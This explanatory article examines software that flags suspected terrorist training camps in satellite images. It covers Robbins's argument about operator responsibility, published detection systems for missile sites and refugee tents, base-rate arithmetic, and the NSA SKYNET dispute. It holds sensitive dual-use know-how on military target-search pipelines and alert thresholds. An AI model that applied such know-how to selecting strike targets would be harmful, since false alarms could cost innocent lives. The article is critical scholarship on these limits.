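# Satellite detection of suspected terrorist training camps and human responsibility for drone strikes

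## The example of the camp, the wedding and the operator

Satellite detection of suspected terrorist training camps is the use of software to search images from orbit for places where armed groups train recruits. When the software finds a likely site, it sends an alert to a human operator. The alert starts an investigation and does not establish that the site is a camp. The operator looks at the image and decides what to do, which may include starting the procedure for a drone strike. People may therefore die as a result of a process that software started, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much of the decision the operator has really made.

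This version of the system comes from a philosophical argument. Robbins (2021) describes it in one paragraph of *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, his doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology. Software examines satellite imagery for terrorist training camps and raises an alert when it detects a new one, which an operator then investigates. If the image turns out to show a wedding celebration, the operator can ignore the alert instead of starting the procedure for a drone strike. Robbins writes that the operator remains in charge throughout and "retains all of the responsibility" for the decision.

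This example is a philosopher's illustration and does not describe a system in use. Robbins does not name an agency that runs the software, give an error rate, or say how long the operator must look. He also does not say what the strike procedure involves. Starting it does not itself fire a weapon, and other people may have to agree before anything is fired.

### The argument behind the example

Robbins was answering a claim from machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that can reason or act ethically. The name dates from a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. Susan Anderson, who co-edited a standard collection on the subject, described the field's ultimate goal as creating "autonomous ethical machines". Researchers call such a machine an artificial moral agent, meaning that it reasons morally about a situation without human input at that moment.

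In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined each of the reasons machine ethicists give for building such agents. The relevant reason here is inevitability. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, for instance, had called these machines "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". They reasoned that robots are entering hospitals and armies and will have to cope with the moral problems there.

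The reply distinguishes where a machine works from what it does there. A morally salient context is a setting in which an action can seriously harm or wrong someone. A moral role is the task of making the moral decision. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly works in a morally salient context because it could hurt a frail resident. Its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Writers disagree about which settings are morally salient. Some list particular sectors, such as health care and the military, while the roboticist Matthias Scheutz counts any everyday situation in which a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that, on this definition, every telephone and kettle that could do some harm would need moral reasoning.

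They then put a dilemma to the machine ethicists, granting for the sake of argument that machines will inevitably work in morally salient contexts. If machine ethicists expect people to give machines moral roles there, they have to show that this is inevitable too, and machines that already do useful work without a moral role count against it. If they don't expect this, they have predicted nothing new, since hospitals have long had microwaves and coffee machines that need no moral reasoning. The satellite software is meant as an example of a machine that is useful without a moral role. It works where lives are at stake, but a person decides whether to dismiss an alert or move towards a strike.

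### From emergency calls to satellite images

The 2018 paper used a different example here, Corti, which is software that analyzes emergency calls for patterns in speech and breathing that suggest cardiac arrest. It passes the result to the dispatcher handling the call, so it is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote of heart attacks, but that is a different condition from cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping. In a heart attack, a blockage starves part of the heart muscle of blood, and the heart usually keeps beating.

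Corti was a real product, and its maker was testing it on calls to Copenhagen's emergency number, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018). Dispatchers there recognised about 73% of cardiac arrests over the telephone, while the software could spot 95%. BloombergQuint's *The AI That Spots Heart Attacks* (2018) gives the software's detection rate as 93% and its average detection time as 48 seconds, more than half a minute faster than the dispatchers.

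When the paper became a chapter of Robbins's dissertation on counter-terrorism, the satellite software replaced Corti as the example, but the reasoning around it stayed almost the same. Robbins credits van Wynsberghe with half of the chapter, though he lists the section with the example among those that most clearly show his own writing. The sentence introducing the example still describes the machines as already in use and "providing a valuable service". That description fit Corti, for which the 2018 paper cited a press report, but Robbins cites no source for the satellite software.

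The substitution also changed the consequences of a mistake. Detection software can raise a false alarm (a false positive) on a place that is not a training camp, such as the wedding, or it can miss a real camp (a false negative). Robbins kept Corti in a later chapter, where he worked through the possible outcomes of an emergency call. The table lists these beside the corresponding outcomes for a satellite image.

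| Outcome | Emergency call | Satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, and the danger is real | The alert may help to save a life | The operator may start the procedure against a real camp |
| Alert, but no danger (false alarm) | An ambulance may set out for nothing | If the operator is also mistaken, a strike may hit a wedding |
| No alert, but the danger is real (miss) | The call goes on as it would have without the software | The camp stays hidden unless someone finds it by other means |
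| No alert, and no danger | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Robbins considered a miss the worst outcome of an emergency call, though no worse than the same call without the software. This assumes that dispatchers do not become less attentive when the software raises no alert. A false alarm is far more serious with satellite images than on the telephone, because a dispatcher can recall an ambulance but a missile strike cannot be undone. The operator's power to dismiss an alert is a safeguard against false alarms but not against misses, because images without an alert never reach the operator.

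Copenhagen's emergency service later tested how dispatchers work with software of this kind. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in which a model analysed 169,049 calls. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once.

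Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests later confirmed by a national registry (93.1%). Those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that could easily be chance. Yet across all the calls, the model had caught 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, so its better detection had not improved recognition by the dispatchers who used it. This may be partly because about 82% of the alerts they saw were false. Only 0.7% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest.

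The dispatchers evidently kept making their own judgements, since in 22 calls they did not recognise a cardiac arrest even though the alert was right. To that extent, the trial supports the picture of a person who remains in charge. But Blomberg and colleagues measured recognition only in calls where the arrest was real, so their main result cannot show how often a false alert misleads a person, and the danger to the wedding comes from a false alert.

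### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military software often describe the operator's position in terms of a "loop", the process that leads to a decision. With a human in the loop, the machine's output has no effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone having the chance to approve or stop it. Robbins illustrates this last arrangement with a drone that has face recognition and a program to kill Osama bin Laden. Once someone switches it on, it finds, tracks and kills whichever man its software matches to bin Laden's face.

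The campaign organisation Human Rights Watch sorted weapons along these lines in 2012, but it also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The satellite software does not meet this definition, because it proposes places for a person to examine and cannot attack them.

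By these definitions, Robbins's operator is in the loop. But in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a military lawyer in the US Army, urges the US Department of Defense to stop assessing AI in these terms, partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. For example, a driver may use adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it covers only speed and distance, the driver merely supervises the system and is on the loop.

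In the satellite case, too, whether a human is in the loop depends on how much of the process the loop includes. The operator is in the loop if it covers the whole path from image to strike. Within the search alone, though, the software sorts the images without anyone approving each result, and its output stands for every image it does not flag.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. An operator who studies a site for a week and one who presses a key after four seconds are equally in the loop, as long as nothing happens without them.

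### Four claims in one paragraph

Robbins makes four claims in his example: the software only detects, the operator can tell a wedding from a camp, the operator keeps all the responsibility, and it is not inevitable that the decision will pass to the machine. Some of these claims could be true and others false. An operator might hold the final decision and still be unable to recognise a wedding from above. We can test the claims in turn by following an alert from image to strike and then asking who is answerable when a strike goes wrong. Other parts of Robbins's dissertation already identify the difficulties.

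The satellite software only detects, which is partly a matter of design. Robbins sees a significant difference between a weapon's algorithm whose function is "detect terrorists" and one whose function is "detect and kill terrorists". Still, a camera can record tents and vehicles, but calling a site a "terrorist training camp" is also a claim about what the people there are preparing to do. Robbins argues that labelling a person a terrorist requires a justification, whether an analyst or an algorithm applies the label, because the label affects that person's freedom. He would also restrict machines to outputs that are not value judgements, and it is debatable whether "training camp" is one. Much depends on whether the operator takes the alert as a reason to examine the site or as confirmation that it is a camp.

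In the example, the operator easily discovers the wedding by looking more closely. Robbins gives some reason to think an operator could do this when he discusses software that searches images for groups of armed people. A person can look at the same image and verify that the people are armed. He is much more doubtful about software that uses massive amounts of data to label someone a terrorist. He asks on what basis a person could overrule it, and expects the person simply to confirm the output. The camp operator is closer to the first situation because the operator can inspect the picture. But this helps only if the picture contains enough information to decide the question and the operator resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it.

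The claim that the operator retains "all" of the responsibility is the strongest of the four. Taken literally, it leaves none for the engineers who trained the software or the commander who set the rules for a strike. It also seems to conflict with Robbins's own introduction, which argues that placing a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful human control, meaning enough control for a person to direct the outcome and fairly answer for it. He writes that it would be "disingenuous" to hold people in the loop who lack this control morally and legally responsible after a critical failure. The two passages are compatible if the camp operator has something those people lack, perhaps more time or better information, but Robbins does not say that the operator has either.

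The example is meant to support the claim about inevitability, which is also the claim that depends least on the facts. One coherent case of a machine in a morally salient context without a moral role is a counterexample to the view that such a machine must have one, even if no agency has ever built the system. The example has less force against a forecast that people will sooner or later hand the decision over, because an arrangement that is possible today may not last. Against that forecast, van Wynsberghe and Robbins place the burden of proof on those who call the handover inevitable, and they think machine ethicists have not supplied the needed argument.

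## Training software to find camps in satellite images

Robbins does not explain how his software would recognise a training camp, but engineers have published systems that search satellite images for other things, such as missile sites and gas wells. Most work in a similar way. The software cuts the images into small tiles, a neural network scores each tile, and a person receives a list of the places with the highest scores. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer changes during training until the scores fit examples that people have labelled. Whether the method could find camps therefore depends on the examples available and on what the people labelling them mean by a camp.

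### From an image to a list of candidates

The builder of such a system has to choose between sharp images and frequent ones. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (Chern, Groener and colleagues, 2020) describes a search system from the defence company Lockheed Martin that can use either kind. Its sharp images come from the WorldView-3 satellite and have a resolution of 0.3 metres, meaning that each pixel covers ground 0.3 metres wide, which is fine enough to find cars. Images from Sentinel-2 have a resolution of only 10 metres, but a new image of the same place arrives every 5 to 12 days.

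Software can detect large objects almost as well in coarse images as in sharp ones. When the Lockheed Martin team searched for gas-fracking wells in Pennsylvania, its software flagged 94% of the real sites in the sharp images and 88% in the coarse ones. But tents are much smaller than the wide cleared pads on which wells stand. A tent four metres across would span about 13 pixels in the sharp image and less than half a pixel in the coarse one.

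Next, the software divides each image into tiles. In Pritt (2020), *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*, the tiles overlap, so that an object at the edge of one tile lies nearer the middle of another. The network passes small filters over the pixels of a tile. Early filters respond to simple features such as edges, later ones respond to combinations of these, and the last stage produces a score. The software keeps every tile that scores above the alert threshold and then removes duplicates, because one aircraft may trigger alerts in several overlapping tiles. One tile in Pritt's test contained only the wing tips of two neighbouring aircraft, but it raised a false alarm because together they had enough of the right features for a high score.

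Labelling the examples takes much more human work. Chern and colleagues needed 404 hours to label 12,214 fracking wells in four parts of the world. For North America they could start from official permits, but they found no public records for Russia, so they searched Siberian oil fields on Google Earth and labelled what appeared to be wells. The trained network then found 90% of the 44 wells in a part of North Dakota outside its training data. Its precision there, the share of alerts that were real, was 85%. Labelling by eye is reasonable for wells because people can recognise them by their appearance.

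Software can also classify whole facilities. The system in *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) sorted images into 63 classes, one of them for false detections, and was right 83% of the time. But someone had already picked out the place to classify in each image. Searching a large scene is harder. Pritt reports that the winners of a public competition to find and classify 60 kinds of object, mostly vehicles, aircraft and ships, scored no more than 30% on the usual measures.

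### The Missouri search for missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), a University of Missouri study, is the best-documented published search for military sites. It covered about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. A surface-to-air missile site typically has four to six launch pads in a ring or half-ring around a control position, often with a road joining them. The area contained 16 such sites, 14 of which were on an existing public list. People found the other two during the study.

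The team had only 94 training examples, all Chinese sites outside the search area. To compensate, it started with a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs, a technique called transfer learning. It also mirrored, rotated and shifted each example and made black-and-white copies, which turned the 94 images into almost 900,000. As counterexamples, it used images of places five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site.

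On images held back from training, the average accuracy was 98.2%, the mean of the sensitivity (96.7%) and the share of empty images that the network correctly identified as empty (99.7%). A similar network trained on a larger set of 2,209 sites from around the world reached only about 96%. Marcum and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chinese sites looking more alike. The accuracy also depends on the contrast images, which showed whatever lay five kilometres from a missile site and were not chosen for their resemblance to one.

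In the search, the software scored 19.7 million overlapping tiles, each 256 metres wide, and kept about 9,300 that scored above 99%. A second program grouped hits that lay close together. It weighted each hit by its neighbours within 150 metres, with closer ones adding more, and ranked the groups by their total weight. This left 2,079 candidates, covering about 0.15% of the land searched, and only 15 of them were real sites.

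The grouping program discarded the sixteenth site, which the network had scored at 99.999%, because no neighbouring tile had passed the threshold. The program treated isolated hits as probable noise, so no reviewer saw the site.

Four people with no experience of satellite images then reviewed the list. They had a one-hour briefing and some printed examples, then accepted or rejected candidates one at a time by pressing a key. They took 42 minutes on average, or a little over one second per candidate. Two people with more experience, one of them a co-author of the study, did the same review. For comparison, three students with about 700 hours' experience each searched the area without the software.

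| | Three students without the software | Four novices with it | Two experienced reviewers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 59.9 hours | 42.3 minutes | 43.0 minutes |
| Share of the 16 sites found | 85.4% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Share of reported sites that were real | 95.2% | 94.8% | 100% |

After a correction for land that the software had skipped, the novices were 81 times faster than the students and about equally accurate. That figure counts only human time, not the roughly 13 hours the computers needed to score the tiles or the additional time to train the network. The groups were tiny and had different people in them, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but the choice of participants can't explain a gap between an hour and several days.

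The result is partly encouraging for Robbins's operator. The list contained more than 2,000 false alarms, and no reviewer accepted more than one of them. People can evidently dismiss a false alarm very quickly when the target has a distinctive shape that they can learn in an hour. But one novice rejected four real sites that the software had found.

### Detecting the parts of a site

The Missouri group later tried to shorten the list of candidates. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, searched the same area with a newer network trained on 101 sites. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites. The researchers then checked each candidate in sharper images, using separate networks to find launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of launcher vehicles. A small additional network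 used the number of parts found to judge whether the place was a missile site.

The best combination that kept every real site cut the list from 354 candidates to 55. Allowing the loss of one real site cut it to 26. Precision, the share of candidates that were real sites, rose from 4.5% to 29% in the first case and 58% in the second. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations and scored them on the same 16 sites, so the best results are probably due partly to luck, and the gain might be smaller in another region.

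Software could look for camps in the same way, by finding tents, vehicles and cleared ground and adding up the evidence, but each of these is evidence for a training camp only if it is more common there than at places people might confuse with one. Suppose that nine in ten training camps have tents, and that nine in ten camps for displaced people do too. Finding tents would then not help distinguish the two, however accurately the software finds them. Launcher vehicles are useful evidence because few other places have them. A firing range might be similarly useful for identifying a training camp, but not every camp would have one, and armies and police forces have them as well.

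### Tents seen from above

Research on detecting tents comes mostly from humanitarian work. *Humanitarian applications of machine learning with remote-sensing data* (Quinn, Nyhan and colleagues, 2018) examines how image analysis could give aid agencies the basic information they often lack about conditions on the ground, using the mapping of refugee settlements as a case study. For *Dwelling Extraction in Refugee Camps Using CNN*, published the same year, Ghorbanzadeh, Tiede and colleagues trained a network on one part of the Minawao refugee camp in Cameroon and tested it on another, using an image with half-metre resolution.

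The network found 98% of the rectangular tents, and 95% of its rectangular-tent labels were correct. For tunnel-shaped tents, which were rarer in the training set, the figures were 86% and 84%. These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose Minawao because it was well organised and its dwellings were easy to distinguish, and they trained and tested the network on the same image. They also looked only for bright tents and larger buildings, and put dark, traditional dwellings in the same class as soil and vegetation. Software built this way could overlook a herders' camp with dark tents, or a group of fighters trying not to stand out.

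Small objects were also a problem. The network processed squares of 16 by 16 pixels, about eight metres across, which could contain more than one small tent or tree, but smaller squares showed too little of the surroundings. Ghorbanzadeh and colleagues suggested that recognising a whole scene might work better than detecting each small object separately. That would suit a search for camps, since a single tent hardly ever matters, but it would require reliably labelled examples of whole scenes.

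The next table compares four kinds of place. It relies on general knowledge of such places, not on a test with satellite images.

| Place | What an image might show | What might help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training camp | Tents or huts, vehicles, groups of people, sometimes a firing range | Repeated drills, or reports from other sources about who runs it |
| Wedding | Tents or awnings, many vehicles, a crowd | It is usually over within days |
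| Herders' camp | A few tents, vehicles, animals and pens | It has livestock and may move with the seasons |
| Displaced persons' camp | Many tents, often in rows, with larger supply buildings | Aid agencies often know of it, and families live there |

Many of the differences between these places become visible only over time. An image taken a week later would show that the wedding guests had gone, but a system that raises an alert from one image does not have the later one yet, and the sharpest images may not be taken often enough. Some commercial satellites photograph the same place nearly every day, but at a resolution of about three metres, so a four-metre tent covers only one or two pixels. Even a long series of images would distinguish a training camp from a herders' camp less easily than it would distinguish either from a wedding, because both camps may stay for weeks.

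Resolution also limits what the operator can check. Robbins argued that a person can confirm from an image whether people are armed. That may be true of a photograph taken nearby or video from a low-flying drone. In a satellite image with a resolution of 0.3 metres, a rifle covers less area than a single pixel, so an operator could count tents and vehicles but could not see from the image whether people were armed. Military satellites may record finer detail. If they do not, anyone investigating an alert needs evidence other than the image that triggered it.

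Designers can reduce some confusion by training the network to label look-alikes separately. Pritt's detector often mistook ground graders (machines that level earth) for excavators, so he added a class for graders, although he had only 83 examples. The share of excavators found rose from 89% to 95%, and precision rose from 81% to 91%. A designer could likewise add classes for weddings and herders' camps. This should help where the places look different, but the only important difference between two sites may be what people are doing there.

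For example, when the Lockheed Martin system searched Crimea for aircraft, it found helicopters and planes at a Russian airbase. It also found an isolated group of crop dusters, which it correctly identified as aircraft, but a person had to recognize that they were for farming.

### Learning with fewer labels

Confirmed training camps are likely to be scarce, and they may not be typical, since most would be camps that an army or a journalist had already found. A network trained on them would learn what those camps look like, and a test on held-back examples would be weak evidence of how well it finds better-hidden camps. None of the studies described so far tested a detector on training camps, so their accuracy figures cannot be applied here. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

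*Near–Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025) trains software on unlabelled images because reliable labels are scarce in an active war zone. It uses near-daily images at three-metre resolution and a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short description and rebuild it. This training requires many images. The study looks for fires and the scars they leave on the ground. A similar method applied to camps might detect something new in an empty valley, but it would have no labels for distinguishing recruits from shepherds.

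Large pretrained models extend the transfer learning used in the Missouri study. They are trained on huge collections of images, often including satellite images, so a new task takes fewer labelled examples. Vision-language models also learn from text that accompanies images, and a user can describe in words what to look for. An agency with a dozen confirmed camps might therefore get better results from such a model than from a network like the one used in 2017. If a user asked for "a terrorist training camp", the model would still rely on whatever images and captions its training data connected with that phrase. The agency would also need confirmed camps and confirmed look-alikes to measure how often the model was right.

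### What the label would have to mean

A missile site is easy to label because its layout largely defines it. But crews move the missiles around, so Marcum and colleagues could not always tell from one image whether a site was active. They counted both active and inactive sites if the pattern of launch pads was clear. This is acceptable in a list of air defences. A training camp, however, has no standard layout, and it is a training camp only while people train there, so an abandoned camp with its huts still standing would be a false alarm if detecting it led to a search for fighters.

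The word "terrorist" adds a deeper difficulty. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, argues that terrorism is poorly suited to measurement by software. Whether a violent act is terrorism depends partly on whether the observer considers it legitimate, so two people may agree on all the facts and still apply the word differently. Governments, and even agencies of the same government, use different definitions. Yee cites a review of more than 100 definitions that found at most one common element, the production of violence.

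A model reproduces the judgements of whoever labelled its training examples, so what it learns depends on how they define terrorism. Some definitions cover only non-state groups. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, state forces killed civilians in nearly twice as many incidents as other groups did, so a model trained under such a definition would leave out most of those incidents. Definitions also change over time. Yee imagines a model trained on the usage of the French Revolution, when "terrorism" meant violence by the state, and points out that it would miss most of what people call terrorism now.

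Yee also objects that models of terrorism are inconsistent with one another, but this argument is weaker. One model he compares predicts the type of weapon used in an attack, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The other predicts where attacks will happen and has a false-positive rate of up to 21%. These are different tasks, and one may be harder, so the difference in performance does not show that the models are based on different ideas of what terrorism is.

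Yee therefore concludes that machine learning should at most identify particular people already known to be terrorists, not search for unknown terrorists or predict attacks. Known individuals are different because nobody needs a theory of terrorism to agree that Osama bin Laden was a terrorist, and software looking for him only has to recognise one man.

Yee's argument is about people and attacks, and it applies only partly to places. "Camp" describes a physical arrangement, and the work on refugee tents shows that software can detect parts of it. "Training" describes an activity, which may leave visible traces such as a firing range. "Terrorist" is a judgement about who the people are and what they intend. Yee's argument applies fully to this judgement, because the arrangement of tents doesn't show either. Government soldiers, police recruits and a militia allied with the government may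 all practise in similar surroundings.

An agency could avoid the need for a universal definition by keeping a list of organisations and counting as a terrorist training camp any place where their members practise with weapons. This would remove much of the disagreement, and Yee accepts that narrower definitions can be justified for a particular purpose. But satellite images don't show who belongs to a listed organisation. Analysts would have to take the labels from informants, intercepted calls or captured documents, and the network would have to predict membership from the appearance of a site. It might still do better than chance if camps in one region tended to be remote or similarly built. It would then be using remoteness as a stand-in for terrorism, and would be most likely to make mistakes about other people who live in remote places, such as herders.

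Yee's exception for known individuals also has a counterpart for known places. The Lockheed Martin software can keep a "watch box" over a chosen site and report changes, such as ships arriving at a port. An agency that had identified a camp by other means could use such software to learn when vehicles came and went, without relying on it to classify the site. Robbins's software, by contrast, detects new camps, so it has to recognise unknown members of a class, which is the use Yee advises against.

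The designers could avoid much of the problem by limiting the alert to what the image shows, for example that tents and vehicles have appeared at a place that was empty a month ago. The operator can check that claim against the image, and it fits Robbins's view that machines should not produce value judgements. However, the list of alerts would be longer, because weddings and herders' camps would also fit the description.

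## Choosing how many false alarms to accept

The number of alerts that reach the operator depends on the threshold the agency sets. A lower threshold catches more camps but also flags more weddings and herders' camps. *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy about software that picks out suspicious messages, compares such a threshold to a control knob. Turning the knob far enough one way removes every false alarm, but the software may then flag nothing.

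An invented example shows how large the numbers can become. Suppose an agency searches 100,000 square kilometres, which its software divides into 400,000 tiles half a kilometre wide. Ten tiles contain a training camp. The table gives made-up results for three thresholds, and the rest of the example uses the middle one.

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Camps flagged (on average) | False alarms | Precision |
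|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | about 8,000 | 0.12% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.45% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 6 | about 200 | 2.9% |

Better software or sharper images could raise sensitivity and lower the false-alarm rate at the same time. With the software and images it already has, the agency can only choose between the rows.

### Why most alerts are false

At the middle threshold the software flags nine camps in ten and wrongly flags only one ordinary tile in 200, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. The reason is the base rate. Only 10 of the 400,000 tiles contain a camp, or 0.0025%. The software flags 90% of those ten, which gives 9 true alerts, and 0.5% of the other 399,990, which gives about 2,000 false ones. Precision is therefore 9 divided by 2,009, or about 0.45%. The same calculation works for any search:

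Precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

When camps are rare, nearly all alerts are false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one tile in 44,000.

Overall accuracy conceals this problem. Software that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9975% of the tiles and would find no camps. Robbins makes the same point about software that looks for terrorists, which could be 99% accurate by classifying everyone as innocent. He puts the number of terrorists in the world at about 100,000, the high end of a US State Department range. He gives this as 0.000014% of the world's population, but the correct figure is about 0.0013%, so he probably forgot to convert a fraction into a percentage. The corrected base rate is about half the base rate of camps in the example.

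Tests can also make precision look much better than it will be in a search if a much larger share of the test tiles contain a target. *Mining and Tailings Dam Detection In Satellite Imagery Using Deep Learning* (Balaniuk, Isupova and Reece, 2020) describes software trained to find mines in Brazil and the dams that hold their waste. Its dataset had 1,397 locations with a mine or dam and 1,463 without, a sensible balance for training. But if the same camp software were tested on that mixture, it would raise about 1,257 true alerts and 7 false ones, a precision of 99.4%.

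Error rates may be worse outside the test. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) argue in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* that a program trained on few and varied cases may learn meaningless correlations and do well only on its training examples. Robbins also notes that terrorist groups change their habits, for example by swapping SIM cards, once they realise what the state is watching for. A group that learned about the satellite search might train indoors, which would lower sensitivity even with the threshold unchanged.

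### The SKYNET dispute

One dispute about base rates in counter-terrorism concerns SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched mobile-phone records from Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides about the programme dated June 2012, and The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces them. The analysts wanted to find couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. They had the phone details of seven known couriers and looked for similar behaviour, such as frequent travel, among about 55 million other "selectors" (identifiers that each point to a phone user).

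The analysts tested the software by hiding one of the seven couriers at a time, training it on the other six and on other Pakistani phone users, and checking whether it could find the hidden one. At a threshold where it missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of a random sample of 100,000 selectors. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

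Critics applied these rates to the whole population. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), reporting on an investigation by the news site Ars Technica, calculates that 0.18% of 55 million people would be about 99,000. The lower rate would still give 4,400. The slides do not estimate the number of couriers, but if there had been 100, the software would have flagged 50 of them along with the 4,400 others, a precision of about 1%.

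Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, also criticised the test. He said that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that the NSA's assessment was worthless if the agency had tested the software on the records used to train it. According to the slides, the analysts avoided the second problem by holding each courier out of the training data in turn. The first problem remains, because with only seven cases, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

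The analysts found it encouraging that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors. That suggests the software did better than chance, but a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier. Among selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and he told The Intercept (2015) that he "absolutely" was not a member of al-Qaeda. A journalist covering al-Qaeda might well travel and make phone calls in the same pattern as a courier. If so, the software correctly detected the pattern, but the pattern had a different explanation, just as a group of tents may be for a wedding rather than a training camp.

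The slides do not mention drone strikes. The 99,000 figure is an estimate of how many people the software would flag at one test setting, and there is no evidence that the NSA put them all on a list, let alone that anyone attacked them. The slides describe the results as preliminary, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used them. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people said. His remark is evidence that phone records contributed to strikes, but not that SKYNET's scores did.

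*Predicting Enemies* (2018), a law review article by Deeks, also suggests a less violent explanation. It describes what appears to be the same program as a way to find people who might have useful intelligence. That would make sense for couriers, since the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one. An agency that hopes a courier will lead it to someone more important has a reason not to kill him.

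### How much a second look helps

In the camp example, an operator first reviews the 2,009 alerts. Suppose a careful operator keeps 90% of the true alerts and rejects 95% of the false ones. This leaves 8.1 camps on average and 100 false alarms, so precision rises to 7.5%. A hastier operator who rejects only 80% of the false alerts leaves 400 of them, and precision is 2%. A second person then checks the alerts the careful operator accepted, keeping 90% of the real camps and rejecting 99% of the false alarms.

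| Stage | Real camps left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.45% |
| After the hasty operator | 8.1 | 400 | 2% |
| After the careful operator | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Careful operator, then an independent check | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |
| Careful operator, then a check that errs on the same images | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

The jump to 88% assumes that the two people's errors are independent, so that a false alarm that fooled the operator is no more likely than any other to fool the second person. This is a strong assumption, because the 100 false alarms still on the list are probably the ones that look most like camps. If the second person accepts all the images the operator accepted, the list stays the same.

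A second person who rejects 99% of the 2,000 false alarms would accept 20 of them. If the two people's errors are independent, only about one of those 20 will be among the 100 that the operator also accepted. If the operator accepted all 20, they all pass both checks, and precision cannot exceed 29%. So an agency cannot multiply the two people's error rates without knowing how often they make the same mistakes.

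A second source of information can repeat the first one's mistake. Zaidan was already on a US terrorist watch list when SKYNET flagged him. An analyst who checked the list would have found an entry that seemed to confirm the result, but that entry might have been based on the same contacts and journeys that led SKYNET to flag him. Similarly, a sharper image of a herders' camp may show the tents more clearly without helping an analyst tell it from a training camp.

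Extra checks also lose real camps. In the example, the software, the careful operator and the independent checker each keep 90% of the camps that reach them, so together they keep 73%. The missed camps are hard to count because nobody examines the tiles that raise no alert. One camp is among about 398,000 such tiles, and inspecting 10,000 of them at random would have only a 2.5% chance of finding it.

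False alarms are easier to count, and Princeton CITP suggests that an agency could learn its false-alarm rate from experience. A reader objected in the comments that investigators learn only which alerts still seem suspicious after a second check. If they trust the software too much, they will find evidence to support its mistakes, and the measured rate will be lower than the true one.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

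Software with low precision can still be useful. Princeton CITP points out that listening to ten innocent conversations may be worthwhile if the eleventh allows the police to stop a serious crime. But in *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier on Security), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that low precision makes software useless for finding terrorist plots. He imagines ten plots hidden among a trillion phone calls, purchases and other events. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent events would raise a billion false alarms for every plot.

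These positions are compatible, because the number of false alarms and the work each one creates both matter. The camp software raises about 220 false alarms for every camp it finds. An operator who spent a minute on each alert could look at them all in about 34 hours, but no police force could investigate a billion false leads.

A standard rule from decision theory makes the comparison exact. As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts it, one should choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a tile contains a camp, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising no alert has an expected cost of p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of missing a camp. Raising one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The software should therefore raise an alert when:

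p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

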